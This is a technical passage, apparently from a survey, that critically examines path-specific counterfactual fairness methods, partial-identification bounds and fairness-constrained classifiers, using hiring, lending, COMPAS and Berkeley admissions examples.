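They applied this to two datasets, with race as the sensitive attribute. In the law school data, the predictor estimates first-year grades from college grades and an entrance exam. In a 2014 survey of British National Health Service staff, it estimates health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation. In both, unfairness rose quickly as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, then stayed fairly level, and rose again near the end of the range. In the law school data, it stayed fairly level from about 0.1 to 0.9, and negative correlations caused less unfairness than positive ones. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slight misfit in the equations causes the first rise and numerical instability causes the second.

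At every correlation, the supposedly fair predictor had a lower unfairness score than two ordinary predictors, one with race among its inputs and one without. This is only limited reassurance, because the scores measure different things. The fair predictor's score is the change in its prediction when race changes, while the ordinary predictors' scores are how far their predictions are from the fair predictor's. That distance would be large for any predictor that used different information, fair or not.

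The results also provide little evidence about PSCF, because path-specific corrections are more sensitive to hidden common causes. In a linear model where nothing hidden influences $A$, correlation between the noise terms changes how the effect of $A$ on each feature divides between paths, but leaves the total effect the same. The four steps would therefore find no unfairness in such a model, apart from small effects of the fitting method, so the unfairness in the two datasets must come mainly from nonlinear terms.

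The linear hiring example shows this. The assumed equations were $M = -2A + C + \epsilon_m$ for the manager's rating and $L = A + 0.5M + \epsilon_l$ for the grade of the last post, and PSCF gave the woman with $C = 1$, $M = 0$ and $L = 2$ a score of 9. Suppose the noise terms in the assumed equations are standard normal. If some hidden quality, such as ambition, influences both features, then part of the association between $M$ and $L$ is not an effect of $M$. The following models all fit the same data:

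| Correlation of the noise terms | Equation for $L$, without noise | Her corrected $L$ | Her corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.45 | $2A + M - 0.5C$ | 4 | 11 |
| 0 | $A + 0.5M$ | 3 | 9 |
| 0.45 | $0.5C$ | 2 | 7 |

If the correlation is 0.45, the manager's rating had no influence on her last post and her grade needs no correction, but if it is $-0.45$, the rating had twice the assumed influence. Setting $A$ to 0 along every path, as in ordinary counterfactual fairness, gives $L = 2$ and a score of 7 in all three models.

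Kilbertus and colleagues sketch a path-specific version of their method but report no results for it. In this version, the predictor uses the estimated noise of a feature on an unfair path and the observed value of a feature on a fair path. This works if the feature on the unfair path does not influence the one on the fair path. In the hiring example it does, so the observed grade would carry the manager's bias into the score.

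Their method also assumes additive noise in both models it compares. A firm can use it to see how much depends on the correlation between $M$ and $L$, but it doesn't cover the case where the noise in $M$ has the opposite sign for women. The firm could therefore get a small result for every plausible correlation and still be making the error in the example $M = A + (1 - 2A)U$, which gave a third of all people a different decision.

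## How much can be said with bounds instead of a single value?

A firm that assumes the wrong equation can make the wrong decision about many people without any sign of the error in the data. An auditor can instead report every value of the unfair effect that fits the data and the causal graph, without choosing an equation. Statisticians call this partial identification. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) defines the best possible bounds as the smallest and largest values of the quantity over all causal models that reproduce the data and satisfy the stated assumptions. Each further assumption excludes some models, so it can narrow the bounds but never widen them.

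### A woman with a career gap

Let $M = 1$ if an applicant has a gap in their employment record. Suppose 30% of men ($A = 0$) and 60% of women ($A = 1$) have one, and no unrecorded factor influences both sex and gaps. What is the chance that a woman applicant with a gap would still have had one if she had been a man?

Write $q$ for the share of people who would have a gap either way. The two percentages then determine the other shares:

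| | No gap as a woman | Gap as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| No gap as a man | $0.1 + q$ | $0.6 - q$ |
| Gap as a man | $0.3 - q$ | $q$ |

No share can be negative, so $q$ lies between 0 and 0.3. The chance we want is $q/0.6$, which lies between 0 and 0.5.

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula. Their probability of necessity, PN, is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without its cause, given that both did occur. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the rates with and without the cause, and nothing confounds them, then

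$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{p_1} \;\leq\; \mathrm{PN} \;\leq\; \frac{\min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)}{p_1}.$$

Here PN is between 0.5 and 1, and the chance that she would have had a gap anyway is $1 - \mathrm{PN}$. Tighter bounds require stronger assumptions.

One such assumption is monotonicity, which here means that being a woman never prevents a gap. The share $0.3 - q$ is then zero, so $q = 0.3$ and the chance is exactly 0.5. This value is one end of the interval, so assuming monotonicity is not a neutral choice. A firm that assumes it would remove the gap from the records of half these women, while a firm that used the other end of the interval would remove it from all of them.

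Sometimes the bounds are enough. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible when the cause more than doubles the rate of the outcome. The formula then puts PN above one half, which meets the "more probable than not" standard without assuming monotonicity. If 61% of women had gaps instead of 60%, our applicant could meet that standard.

This result no longer holds if $A$ and $M$ have hidden common causes. Observational data alone are then consistent with any PN from 0 to 1, even under monotonicity, although adding experimental results can narrow the range again.

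Monotonicity is also weaker when $M$ has more than two levels. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) finds that for ordered outcomes it narrows the bounds but does not by itself produce a single value. Suppose 50% of men have no gap, 30% a short one and 20% a long one, compared with 20%, 30% and 50% of women. Even if being a woman never shortens a gap, all the women with a short gap might have had the same gap had they been men, or all of them might have had none. The stronger assumption of a monotone mechanism, which also preserves ranks, implies that they would have had none.

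The bounds can be narrow for the population but wide for one applicant. If the firm rejects everyone with a gap and the path through $M$ is unfair, PIU is $0.9 - 2q$, so it lies between 0.3 and 0.9. If only 2% of men and 4% of women had gaps, PIU would be between 0.02 and 0.06, which is narrow enough for most purposes. Chikahara and colleagues use an upper bound on PIU to train classifiers. But even at these lower rates, the chance that a woman with a gap would also have had one as a man could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

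### Listing every possible response

Wu and colleagues extended this reasoning to any set of paths and any facts about a person. A noise term can have infinitely many values, but there are only finitely many ways for a categorical feature to respond to its causes. In the example there are four: a gap in both cases, in neither, only as a woman, or only as a man. Each is a response function. The method has four steps:

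1. For each variable, list every function from the values of its direct causes to its own values.
2. Assign an unknown probability to each combination of functions, one for each variable.
3. Require these probabilities to be non-negative, add up to 1 and reproduce the distribution of the data.
4. Write the unfair effect as a sum of these probabilities, using only combinations that fit the person's recorded features, and find its minimum and maximum.

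The constraints and the effect are both linear in the unknowns, so linear programming can find the bounds. The method can handle a recanting witness, because the witness's response function gives its value under both values of $A$.

Wu and colleagues judge fairness by comparing the interval with their tolerance $\tau$. The decision rule is fair if the whole interval lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, and unfair if the whole interval lies above $\tau$ or below $-\tau$. Otherwise, the data are not enough to determine whether the rule is fair.

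The number of unknowns grows very fast. A variable with $v$ values, whose causes have $c$ combinations of values, has $v^c$ response functions. A yes-or-no variable with one, two, three or four yes-or-no causes therefore has 4, 16, 256 or 65,536 response functions. The total is the product of these counts over all variables. Wu and colleagues argue that only the variables responsible for the ambiguity need response functions, such as the recanting witness or the variables that a hidden cause influences.

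Assuming independent noise terms makes the probability of a combination a product of unknowns, so in general the problem is no longer linear and becomes harder to solve.

### What the intervals looked like in tests

Wu and colleagues first simulated four yes-or-no variables with a hidden common cause, and bounded the path-specific effect for people with given features. All four intervals they report contain the true effect. One runs from −0.4548 to 0.5452, with a true value of 0.1507. But each interval is exactly 1 wide, which is the width we would get if we knew these people's actual acceptance rate (45.48% in this example) and their counterfactual rate could be anything from 0 to 1. The true value could not have fallen outside such an interval, so the test provides little evidence of how useful the method is.

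The results were much better with independent noise terms. The first row below shows an average path-specific effect, and the others show effects along all paths for groups with given features. The verdicts use Wu and colleagues' tolerance of 0.1.

| Effect | True value | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population average | 0.179 | 0.177 to 0.184 | unfair |
| Group 1 | 0.344 | 0.088 to 0.505 | undecided |
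| Group 2 | −0.056 | −0.078 to −0.021 | fair |
| Group 3 | 0.232 | 0.128 to 0.285 | unfair |
| Group 4 | 0.080 | 0.011 to 0.150 | undecided |

An older method had given a range of −0.261 to 0.266 for the population average, which is inconclusive. However, the result for group 1, which has the largest unfair effect in the table, also remains inconclusive.

On the Adult dataset, Wu and colleagues reduced seven attributes to two values each and compared eight groups. At the same tolerance, their intervals make four groups unfair and one fair, and leave three undecided. The older method left four undecided, so the tighter bounds changed the verdict on one group. (The paper gives the size of the dataset as 65,123 records. That is the usual 48,842 plus the 16,281 test records, so the test set may have been in the data twice.)

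### Berkeley without a causal graph

All of this assumes that the causal graph is known. Rossetto and Antonucci (2026), in *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*, assume only the order of the variables that the question implies. For instance, asking about the direct effect of sex on admission assumes that sex comes before the choice of department and that both come before the admission decision. The variables may have any hidden common causes.

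For the six largest Berkeley departments, there are 2 possible values of sex, $6^2 = 36$ response functions for department and $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ for admission, which gives 294,912 combinations with one unknown for each. Rossetto and Antonucci merge all combinations that are equivalent for both the data and the quantity being bounded, which reduces the number of unknowns to 60 without changing the bounds.

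The average direct effect of being a woman is then between −0.691 and 0.688. With the usual causal graph and its independence assumptions, it is 0.043, slightly in women's favour. Rossetto and Antonucci conclude that inferring a lack of discrimination from the single figure could be completely wrong. That is true, but the wide interval is not evidence of discrimination either. It allows for models that few people would defend, in which something hidden influences both an applicant's sex and the committee's decision.

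Even under their strongest set of additional assumptions, which work like the results of perfect experiments on sex and department, the interval runs from −0.489 to 0.637. Such experiments cannot establish cross-world independence, so much of the precision of the figure 0.043 comes from an assumption that nobody can test.

Bhadane and colleagues bounded a simpler quantity, the effect of sex on admission if everyone had to apply to the same department. Their test of the Berkeley records amounts to checking whether the bounds for every department include zero. Their formula implies that the width of a department's interval is 2 minus the share of women who applied there minus the share of men who did. The average width across the six departments is 1.67, and the maximum possible is 2. The test can therefore detect only extreme discrimination, so passing it is weak evidence of fairness.

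One can also assume a limit on how strong the hidden causes are. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) does this for path-specific effects, bounding the probabilities that make up each effect and then combining the bounds. Combining separate bounds can give a looser result than necessary. In the Berkeley data, adding up Rossetto and Antonucci's bounds for the separate terms gives an upper limit of 2.3 for an effect that cannot exceed 1, whereas bounding the whole effect at once gives 0.688.

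### Age and the COMPAS score

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica published a dataset of these scores in 2016. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Saeyoung Rho and two colleagues used this dataset to estimate how race, age and sex influence the score. They reduced every variable to two values. They split age into under and over 30 and prior offences into at most two and more than two, and they counted any score above 5 as high.

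Rho and colleagues sample causal models instead of optimising over them. They proved that hidden variables with a limited number of states can represent any causal model of such data. For age, they used 40 states. In each round, the algorithm assigns every defendant a hidden state, adjusts the response functions to fit the records, and redraws the probabilities of the states. It then computes the effect in the resulting model. They discarded 2,000 rounds, kept 4,000, and reported the range of the middle 95% of the computed effects.

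| Effect of changing age from under 30 to over 30 | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Direct path to the score | −0.0043 to 0.0983 |
| Path through prior offences | 0.0513 to 0.2426 |

The interval for the direct path includes zero, so we cannot conclude whether age directly affects the score. Being over 30 might raise the share of high scores by nearly ten percentage points. But if the model is right, a direct effect of more than ten points either way is unlikely.

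The tolerance determines whether such a limit is enough to decide the case. At $\tau = 0.1$, the direct path passes Wu and colleagues' test even though we don't know the sign of its effect. The path through prior offences is undecided, even though its interval excludes zero. At $\tau = 0.05$, the path through prior offences fails and the direct path is undecided. An auditor should therefore set the tolerance before seeing the intervals.

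These intervals are also not worst-case bounds. Where the data do not determine the effect, its distribution over the sampled models depends on the starting assumptions about hidden states and response functions, and more data will not remove that dependence. Some models with no effect through prior offences may fit the records well but be rare in the sample. Rho and colleagues suggest approximating the worst-case bounds with the smallest and largest sampled values.

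The direct effect of age is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. When Rho and colleagues computed it within one age group instead of for everybody, the interval was −0.2354 to 0.0009, almost entirely on the other side of zero. Both results can be correct if hidden factors link age to the score, but they don't settle whether the effect is positive or negative.

The graph matters even more for race. Rho and colleagues learned the graph from the data with a search algorithm and corrected it using background knowledge. The corrected graph has no causal path from race to the score, so every path-specific effect of race was zero before the sampling began. They did find that hidden common causes made high scores 23 to 28 percentage points more likely for Black defendants. They acknowledge that a different search algorithm could produce a different graph.

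### How many people does a path harm?

Yan and colleagues bound the share of people whom a change makes worse off along a chosen path. They write about medicine and housing policy, but if the change is in a sensitive attribute, this is the share of people whom the unfair path harms. Direct harm is

$$P\big(Y_1(M_0) < Y_0(M_0)\big),$$

where a higher $Y$ is better. Indirect harm is $P(Y_1(M_1) < Y_1(M_0))$. The two need not add up to the total. If half the people lose through the direct path and gain the same amount back through the mediator, and the other half do the opposite, each path harms half the population but the total change harms nobody.

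The bounds compare two distributions. Let $F_1(t)$ be the share of people with an outcome of at most $t$ after the change, and $F_0(t)$ the share before it. If 60% are at or below $t$ after the change and only 30% were before, at least 30% must have dropped from above $t$. The best lower bound uses the $t$ with the largest gap:

$$\max\Big(0,\; \max_t\,[F_1(t) - F_0(t)]\Big) \;\leq\; \text{harm} \;\leq\; 1 - \max\Big(0,\; \max_t\,[F_0(t) - F_1(t)]\Big).$$

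For yes-or-no outcomes, the upper bound needs a small adjustment.

Yan and colleagues compute the bounds separately for people with the same background characteristics and then average them, which can narrow the interval considerably. In the career-gap example, if a gap means rejection, being a woman harms a share $0.6 - q$ of people, between 30% and 60%. Suppose there are two equally large trades. In one, 10% of men and 20% of women have gaps, and in the other, 50% of men and all women do. The overall rates are still 30% and 60%, but harm is between 10% and 20% in the first trade and exactly 50% in the second, so the average is between 30% and 35%. This calculation assumes that sex does not influence the choice of trade.

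The method was applied to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that randomly offered housing vouchers to low-income families. The outcome was adults' mental health and the mediator was neighbourhood poverty.

| | Estimated bounds | Allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 0.319 to 0.459 | 0.274 to 0.542 |
| Indirect harm | 0.042 to 0.935 | 0.000 to 0.969 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the vouchers harmed at least 27% of participants in ways unrelated to neighbourhood poverty, even though the average effect on mental health was favourable. If correct, this is an important result that the average effect doesn't show. But the 27% includes any worsening, however slight, and the estimate still relies on the assumptions of cross-world independence and no unmeasured common causes of poverty and mental health. The result also depends on the estimation method, since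 a simpler estimator gave a lower bound of 0.122 instead of 0.319.

The interval for indirect harm is almost useless. This can happen when a change barely affects the distribution of a continuous outcome, because both gaps in the formula are then close to zero and the bounds approach 0 and 1. The upper bound can be this high because nearly everyone could have moved down slightly while a few people moved from the bottom to the top. An auditor therefore learns least about individual harm when the two distributions look alike.

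### Continuous mediators

Bounds on a person's own counterfactual get wider as the records become more precise. In the career-gap example, 60% of women have a gap, and at most half of them could have had one as men because only 30% of men do. If only 20% of women shared this applicant's record, anywhere from none to all of them could have had a gap as men, so the interval would run from 0 to 1. With a continuous rating, almost nobody shares her exact value, so the men's distribution hardly restricts what her rating would have been as a man.

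Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification of Continuous Outcomes with a Curvature Sensitivity Model*, prove that when the equations have at least two noise terms, a woman's expected rating as a man could be anywhere from the lowest to the highest rating that men receive. Requiring the equations to be smooth does not narrow this range, however smooth they are.

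Limiting how the noise terms combine can narrow the bounds. The combinations of noise that produce a given rating form a curve or surface, and the method sets a maximum curvature $\kappa$ for that curve or surface. If $\kappa$ is high, the bounds still cover nearly every possible value. Even $\kappa = 0$ usually gives an interval instead of a single value.

In the linear hiring example, the woman's rating was at the 84th percentile among women with her test result. Comparable men have an average rating of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so preserving her rank gives a corrected rating of 2 and reversing it gives 0. With $\kappa = 0$, the interval is about −0.1 to 2.1, which contains both.

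An employer would probably struggle to justify a particular $\kappa$, since the data do not determine it. Melnychuk and colleagues also cannot compute the exact bounds for a given $\kappa$, and their neural network sometimes produces intervals that are too narrow, which is a serious fault in a method meant to show how much we don't know. Saporta (2026), in *Credible Bounds for Causal Quantities with Continuous Outcomes*, proposes Bayesian bounds that express different levels of confidence, but where the data contain no information about one person's counterfactual, any extra precision has to come from the prior.

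An employer could get narrower bounds by dividing the ratings into "high" and "low", but these would describe a coarser quantity than the one PSCF needs. If we keep the continuous rating and trust every other equation in the hiring example, then with $\kappa = 0$ the woman's corrected score is between about 4.8 and 9.2. The man scored 7, so the bounds do not determine which of the two should rank higher.

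## Can a classifier be made individually fair without assuming the equations?

When bounds on a corrected score are too wide to rank two applicants, a firm can look for a classifier that is fair whichever equations are true, instead of correcting features. The simplest such classifier leaves out $A$ and every feature on an unfair path.

### Leaving features out

Changing $A$ along the unfair paths alters only $A$ itself and the features on those paths. A classifier that uses none of them has the same inputs in the actual and counterfactual worlds and makes the same decision, so PIU, the share of people whose decision would change, is zero. This is true for any equations, even with hidden common causes. Kusner and colleagues gave the rule in the supplement to their 2017 paper, which lets a classifier use features that lie on no unfair path but not $A$. The guarantee depends only on the causal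 graph, so it fails if someone has overlooked an unfair path.

Leaving out every variable on an unfair path can discard much of the information that distinguishes applicants. In the linear hiring example, $A$ is 1 for women, $C$ is a skills test, $M$ is a manager's biased rating and $L$ is the grade of the last post. $M$ and $L$ are both on the unfair path $A \to M \to L \to Y$, so only $C$ can be used. If half the applicants are women, the best prediction of the historical score from $C$ alone is $3C - 1.5$. The four applicants we compared earlier all had $C = 1$, so they all get 1.5, whereas PSCF gave them 9, 3, 5 and 7.

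Removal looks more accurate than PSCF here. With standard normal noise, its mean squared error is 10.25 higher than that of the ordinary prediction, while PSCF's is 12.5 higher. PSCF is designed to depart from the biased historical scores, whereas removal predicts a value halfway between the averages for men and women. Accuracy on biased labels is therefore a poor measure of how much information about an applicant a method uses.

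Chikahara and colleagues object that removing features can be wasteful. If an applicant's number of children depends only slightly on sex and mostly on something useful for the job, such as communication skills, dropping that feature greatly reduces accuracy and hardly improves fairness.

Another weakness of path-specific counterfactual fairness is that it does not limit how strong the influence along a fair path may be. Suppose that only the direct path is unfair, so the firm drops $A$ and fits a linear regression on the other three features. Their true weights are 1 for $C$, 1 for $M$ and 2 for $L$, but the regression gives them 0.78, 1.28 and 1.89. The manager's biased rating gains weight because a low rating is evidence that the applicant is a woman, and the firm used to take a point off women's scores. The new rule satisfies the definition, since $A$ is no longer an input, but it brings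 back part of the direct discrimination through $M$.

Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, saw the same thing in simulations. When they trained a neural network to ignore the sensitive attribute, the weights of two correlated features, which should have been 1, fell by about 0.5 each. They therefore add a second requirement. If $f$ is the prediction, $x$ a sensitive attribute such as age and $w$ a feature whose influence is fair, they want

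$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\partial f}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial}{\partial w}E[Y \mid x, w, \ldots].$$

The prediction must not respond to age, and it must respond to $w$ exactly as the historical outcome does. The method first trains an ordinary network, then continues training it with a penalty for violating either requirement. In the hiring example, the ideal result is $C + M + 2L$ plus a constant, which removes the direct effect and keeps the other weights unchanged.

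Edström and colleagues prove that both requirements can hold only if age does not change the effect of $w$ on the expected outcome. If an employer has given older applicants less credit for the same qualification, no rule that ignores age can match the credit given in the past at every age, so the user has to compromise. The method requires a causal graph but no assumption about the form of the equations. Its main algorithm, however, covers only direct unfair paths. For longer paths, they propose applying it in sequence and generating new values for the affected features, which again requires knowing how a person's noise carries over to the new values.

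### A bound from two acceptance rates

Chikahara and colleagues keep all the features and penalise the classifier during training. Let

$$\alpha = P(\hat{Y}_0 = 1), \qquad \beta = P(\hat{Y}_{1|\pi} = 1).$$

So $\alpha$ is the acceptance rate if everyone had $A = 0$, and $\beta$ is the rate if $A$ were 1 along the unfair paths only. Both are population averages, which we can estimate without structural equations. PIU also depends on how the two decisions go together in the same person, which the data do not reveal. If they were independent, PIU would be $\alpha(1-\beta) + \beta(1-\alpha)$. The central theorem states that the true PIU is at most twice this value:

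$$\mathrm{PIU} \leq 2\big[\alpha(1-\beta) + \beta(1-\alpha)\big].$$

The proof is short. PIU is the share of people who are accepted only in the second case plus the share accepted only in the first. The former share is at most $\beta$ and at most $1-\alpha$, while the latter is at most $\alpha$ and at most $1-\beta$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{PIU} \leq \min(\beta, 1-\alpha) + \min(\alpha, 1-\beta).$$

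Exchanging $\alpha$ with $\beta$, or acceptances with refusals, changes neither this expression nor the bound in the theorem. We can therefore assume that $\alpha + \beta \leq 1$, which makes the right-hand side $\alpha + \beta$. It remains to show that $\alpha + \beta \leq 2\alpha + 2\beta - 4\alpha\beta$, and this follows from

$$\alpha + \beta - 4\alpha\beta = (\alpha+\beta)\big(1 - (\alpha+\beta)\big) + (\alpha-\beta)^2 \geq 0.$$

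No factor smaller than 2 would work, because when both rates are one half, independence gives a PIU of one half but the true value can be 1.

### The estimator and the penalty

To estimate the two rates, the method reweights the training data. In the simulated job that requires strength, $A$ is 1 for men, $Q$ is qualifications, $D$ the number of children and $M$ strength. The direct path and the path through $D$ are unfair. If $c_i$ is the classifier's probability of accepting applicant $i$, and there are $n$ applicants, the estimates are

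$$\hat\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{women}} \frac{c_i}{P(A=0 \mid q_i)},$$

$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{men}} \frac{c_i}{P(A=1 \mid q_i)} \cdot \frac{P(m_i \mid A=0, q_i, d_i)}{P(m_i \mid A=1, q_i, d_i)}.$$

Men already have the values of $A$ and $D$ that we want for $\beta$, but their strength should be distributed as it is among women. The last fraction makes this adjustment. Suppose half the applicants are women, and that 80% of men but only 20% of women are strong, whatever their qualifications and number of children. A strong man then has a weight of $2 \times 0.2/0.8 = 0.5$, and a man who isn't strong has a weight of $2 \times 0.8/0.2 = 8$. Chikahara and colleagues rewrite the fraction with Bayes' theorem, so they only need models that predict sex from the other features. They fit these models before training the classifier.

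Training then minimises

$$\text{average prediction loss} + \lambda\big[\hat\alpha(1-\hat\beta) + \hat\beta(1-\hat\alpha)\big],$$

where a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on fairness. The method still needs the correct causal graph and the usual assumptions behind an average path-specific effect: no recanting witness, no unmeasured common causes, cross-world independence, and both sexes at every combination of the other features. The models for the weights also have to be accurate. So the method avoids structural equations, but it needs essentially everything that FIO needs.

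For some graphs with a hidden common cause, Chikahara and colleagues replace the two rates in the penalty with upper and lower limits. On simulated data, they reported an accuracy of 95.7% for this version, compared with 97.2% for an unconstrained classifier. But under the simulation's equations, about 96% of applicants are hired, so hiring everybody would have been about as accurate.

### What happens when the bound reaches zero

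The theorem is correct, but the bound depends only on two rates, and these contain little information about individuals:

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Average unfair effect | Possible PIU | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 to 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 |

FIO requires the average effect to be near zero, so it allows the last row, where every decision might depend on sex. The penalty does not allow it, but it also objects to classifiers that are perfectly fair. A classifier that leaves out $A$ and $D$ has a PIU of exactly zero. If it accepts 30% of applicants, though, its upper bound is 0.84. (Chikahara and colleagues list the bound as zero for this classifier, but their formula gives zero only if it accepts everybody or nobody.)

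The bound is zero only when both rates are 0 or both are 1, and the same is true of the sharper limit from the proof. To guarantee a PIU of at most 5% with equal rates, a firm would have to accept fewer than 1.3% of applicants or more than 98.7%. With the sharper limit, these figures become 2.5% and 97.5%.

In general, nearly everyone then gets the same decision, though men whose strength is rare among women can get a different one. The penalty hardly applies to these men because the rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both use the strength that people have when $A$ is 0. A classifier could refuse all women and most men, hire the strongest men, and still have a bound of zero.

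Something like this may have happened in the synthetic experiment. Women are 40% of the applicants, and under the simulated equations the firm hires about 30% of them, so a classifier that accepted every woman could be at most 72% accurate. Chikahara and colleagues' method reached 80%, so if its bound was as close to zero as they report, it must have rejected nearly every woman. Few people would call this result a success, even though the method's PIU was about 5% and its decisions may well have depended little on the unfair paths.

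One improvement would be to apply the bound separately to people with the same values of the features that $A$ does not influence. Suppose 20% of applicants hold a required licence, which does not depend on sex, and the firm accepts exactly those people. The overall bound is 0.64, but the bound is zero within each group, with or without a licence. This version would therefore let decisions vary with the licence. Driving the separate bounds to zero would still remove most of the information in the mediators, so the result would be close to leaving the mediators out.

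### The 2021 comparison on real data

Chikahara and colleagues also tested the methods on the Adult and German Credit datasets, using Chiappa's causal graphs.

| Method | Adult | German Credit |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 83.2% | 81% |
| FIO | 81.2% | 78% |
| Chikahara and colleagues' method | 75.2% | 75% |
| Leaving features out | 74.7% | 73% |
| PSCF | 73.4% | 76% |

According to Delve's *The Adult dataset*, always predicting the lower income would be right for about 76% of the people in Adult, or 75.22% if we drop records with missing values. The new method is therefore no more accurate than this constant prediction, as we would expect if the penalty had made nearly all its decisions the same. Its accuracy was also 75.2% when Chikahara and colleagues replaced the neural network with logistic regression. The interval for its error rate was then 24.1% to 25.5%, which includes the constant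 prediction's error of 24.78%.

Removal did poorly because marital status influences education and work in the Adult graph, so all three are on unfair paths and only age and nationality are left. Chikahara and colleagues conclude from the logistic regression results that their method is significantly more accurate than removal. But they give removal's accuracy as 74.4% in one place and its error as 26.6% in another, which add up to 101%. If the accuracy figure is right, the two methods' intervals probably overlap.

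We can conclude very little from the German Credit results. The test set had only 100 people, so each percentage point is one person, and a classifier that always predicted a good risk would be right for about 70 of them. Chikahara and colleagues found no significant differences on this dataset when they used logistic regression.

### Why FIO and PSCF changed places

Chiappa had found PSCF-VAE about four points more accurate than FIO on the Adult dataset, whereas FIO is more accurate in the table above. The two papers tested different versions of both methods.

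Chiappa's FIO averaged over the mediators, whereas Chikahara and colleagues applied FIO's constraint to a neural network that uses each person's own marital status, education and work. Their version of PSCF appears to have skipped abduction, as in the synthetic experiment. In both papers, the method that ignored more of the individual's information (FIO in Chiappa's, PSCF in Chikahara's) scored between 73% and 74%.

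We therefore can't conclude from either ranking that one fairness criterion reduces accuracy more than the other. FIO's accuracy of 81.2% is only two points below that of the unconstrained classifier, which suggests that limiting the average unfair effect reduces accuracy only slightly on this dataset. The closed-form solution of Nabi and Benkeser would be a better baseline for comparing the criteria, because it gives the smallest possible error under that constraint. It requires an estimate of the average effect, so it too needs a graph without recanting witnesses.

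*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) proposes assessing each path separately, dividing the reduction in the gap between groups by the increase in prediction loss when the path is blocked. Blocking a path with a high ratio narrows the gap with relatively little added loss. This would help a firm that loses most of its accuracy by blocking one doubtful path, though the loss would still be measured against the biased labels.

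### Newer ways around the equations

Some recent methods replace the structural equations with other assumptions. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, for example, assumes that a known function recovers each person's latent context and that, given this context, the remaining noise is independent of the sensitive attribute. If nobody can justify such a function, an auditor can still report a range, as in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, but this does not produce a classifier.

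Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, do without even a causal graph. They consider lenders whose data are spread over several institutions, for example a bank with account histories and an employer with income records. The method has three steps:

1. Each institution tests whether a deliberately blurred version of the sensitive attribute helps predict each of its features from the others. This gives a list of features that the attribute may influence.
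2. People then decide, as a matter of policy, which features are unaffected, which are permitted mediators and which are forbidden proxies.
3. A generator edits the permitted mediators to fit another value of the attribute, and training penalises the classifier if its prediction changes.

On three datasets, from credit, healthcare and criminal justice, this reduced the share of decisions that flip by up to 98% compared with strong baselines, without reducing accuracy. The improvement in stability is large, but it was measured on generated counterfactuals, not true ones. Wasif and colleagues state that their screening is not causal identification. A feature can be correlated with the attribute without being influenced by it, and the generator's edits are only one of many ways to pair women's features with men's.

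Another difference is that path-specific counterfactual fairness lets the decision change when a permitted mediator changes, whereas Wasif and colleagues penalise such changes. Their classifier may therefore lose some of the fair influence that PSCF is meant to keep.

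## What must someone supply and defend to use PSCF in a real decision?

A bank wants a model to take over from its loan officers by predicting the scores they would have given. Applicants get one point for every thousand dollars of income, $I$, and one for every year of credit history, $H$, and the bank lends to anyone with at least 50 points. The officers also took four points off women's scores. With $A = 1$ for women, the equations are

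$$I = 42 - 8A + U_I, \qquad H = 10 - 4A + U_H, \qquad S = I + H - 4A.$$

Suppose women earn 8,000 dollars less than men on average, and their credit histories are four years shorter because couples often borrowed in the husband's name. A woman with an income of 38,000 dollars and six years of history scores $38 + 6 - 4 = 40$ and gets no loan. To correct her score with PSCF, the bank needs five things that a refused applicant could dispute: a causal graph, a judgement of whether each path is fair, a baseline value, a functional form for the equations and permission to use her sex.

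### The graph

The bank's analysts could draw the graph together with outside experts on credit and the labour market. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, tried this for a simulated lender. Two experts independently chose the direct causes of the loan decision and judged which arrows were admissible. Their agreement was 0.81 on the causes and 0.74 on admissibility, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is fairly good, but both experts could have made the same mistake.

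Leaving an arrow out of the causal graph is the most dangerous mistake. In simulated data with direct discrimination against women, Kareem and Çeliktaş estimated that 43% of decisions would change if sex changed along the inadmissible paths. When they omitted the arrow from sex to the decision, the estimate fell to 1.2%. Adding an unnecessary arrow instead hardly changed the estimate. The Alan Turing Institute's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, a catalogue entry for practitioners, warns that an assessment with a missing arrow may certify an unfair model and has no internal way to detect the error.

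The bank can use data to find some arrows missing from its graph. If sex had no direct influence on the officers' scores, women and men with the same income and history should have the same average score, but the bank's records show a gap of four points. But records usually can't show which way an arrow points or rule out a hidden common cause. A refused applicant could therefore argue that the bank reversed an arrow or overlooked a path, such as one through part-time work.

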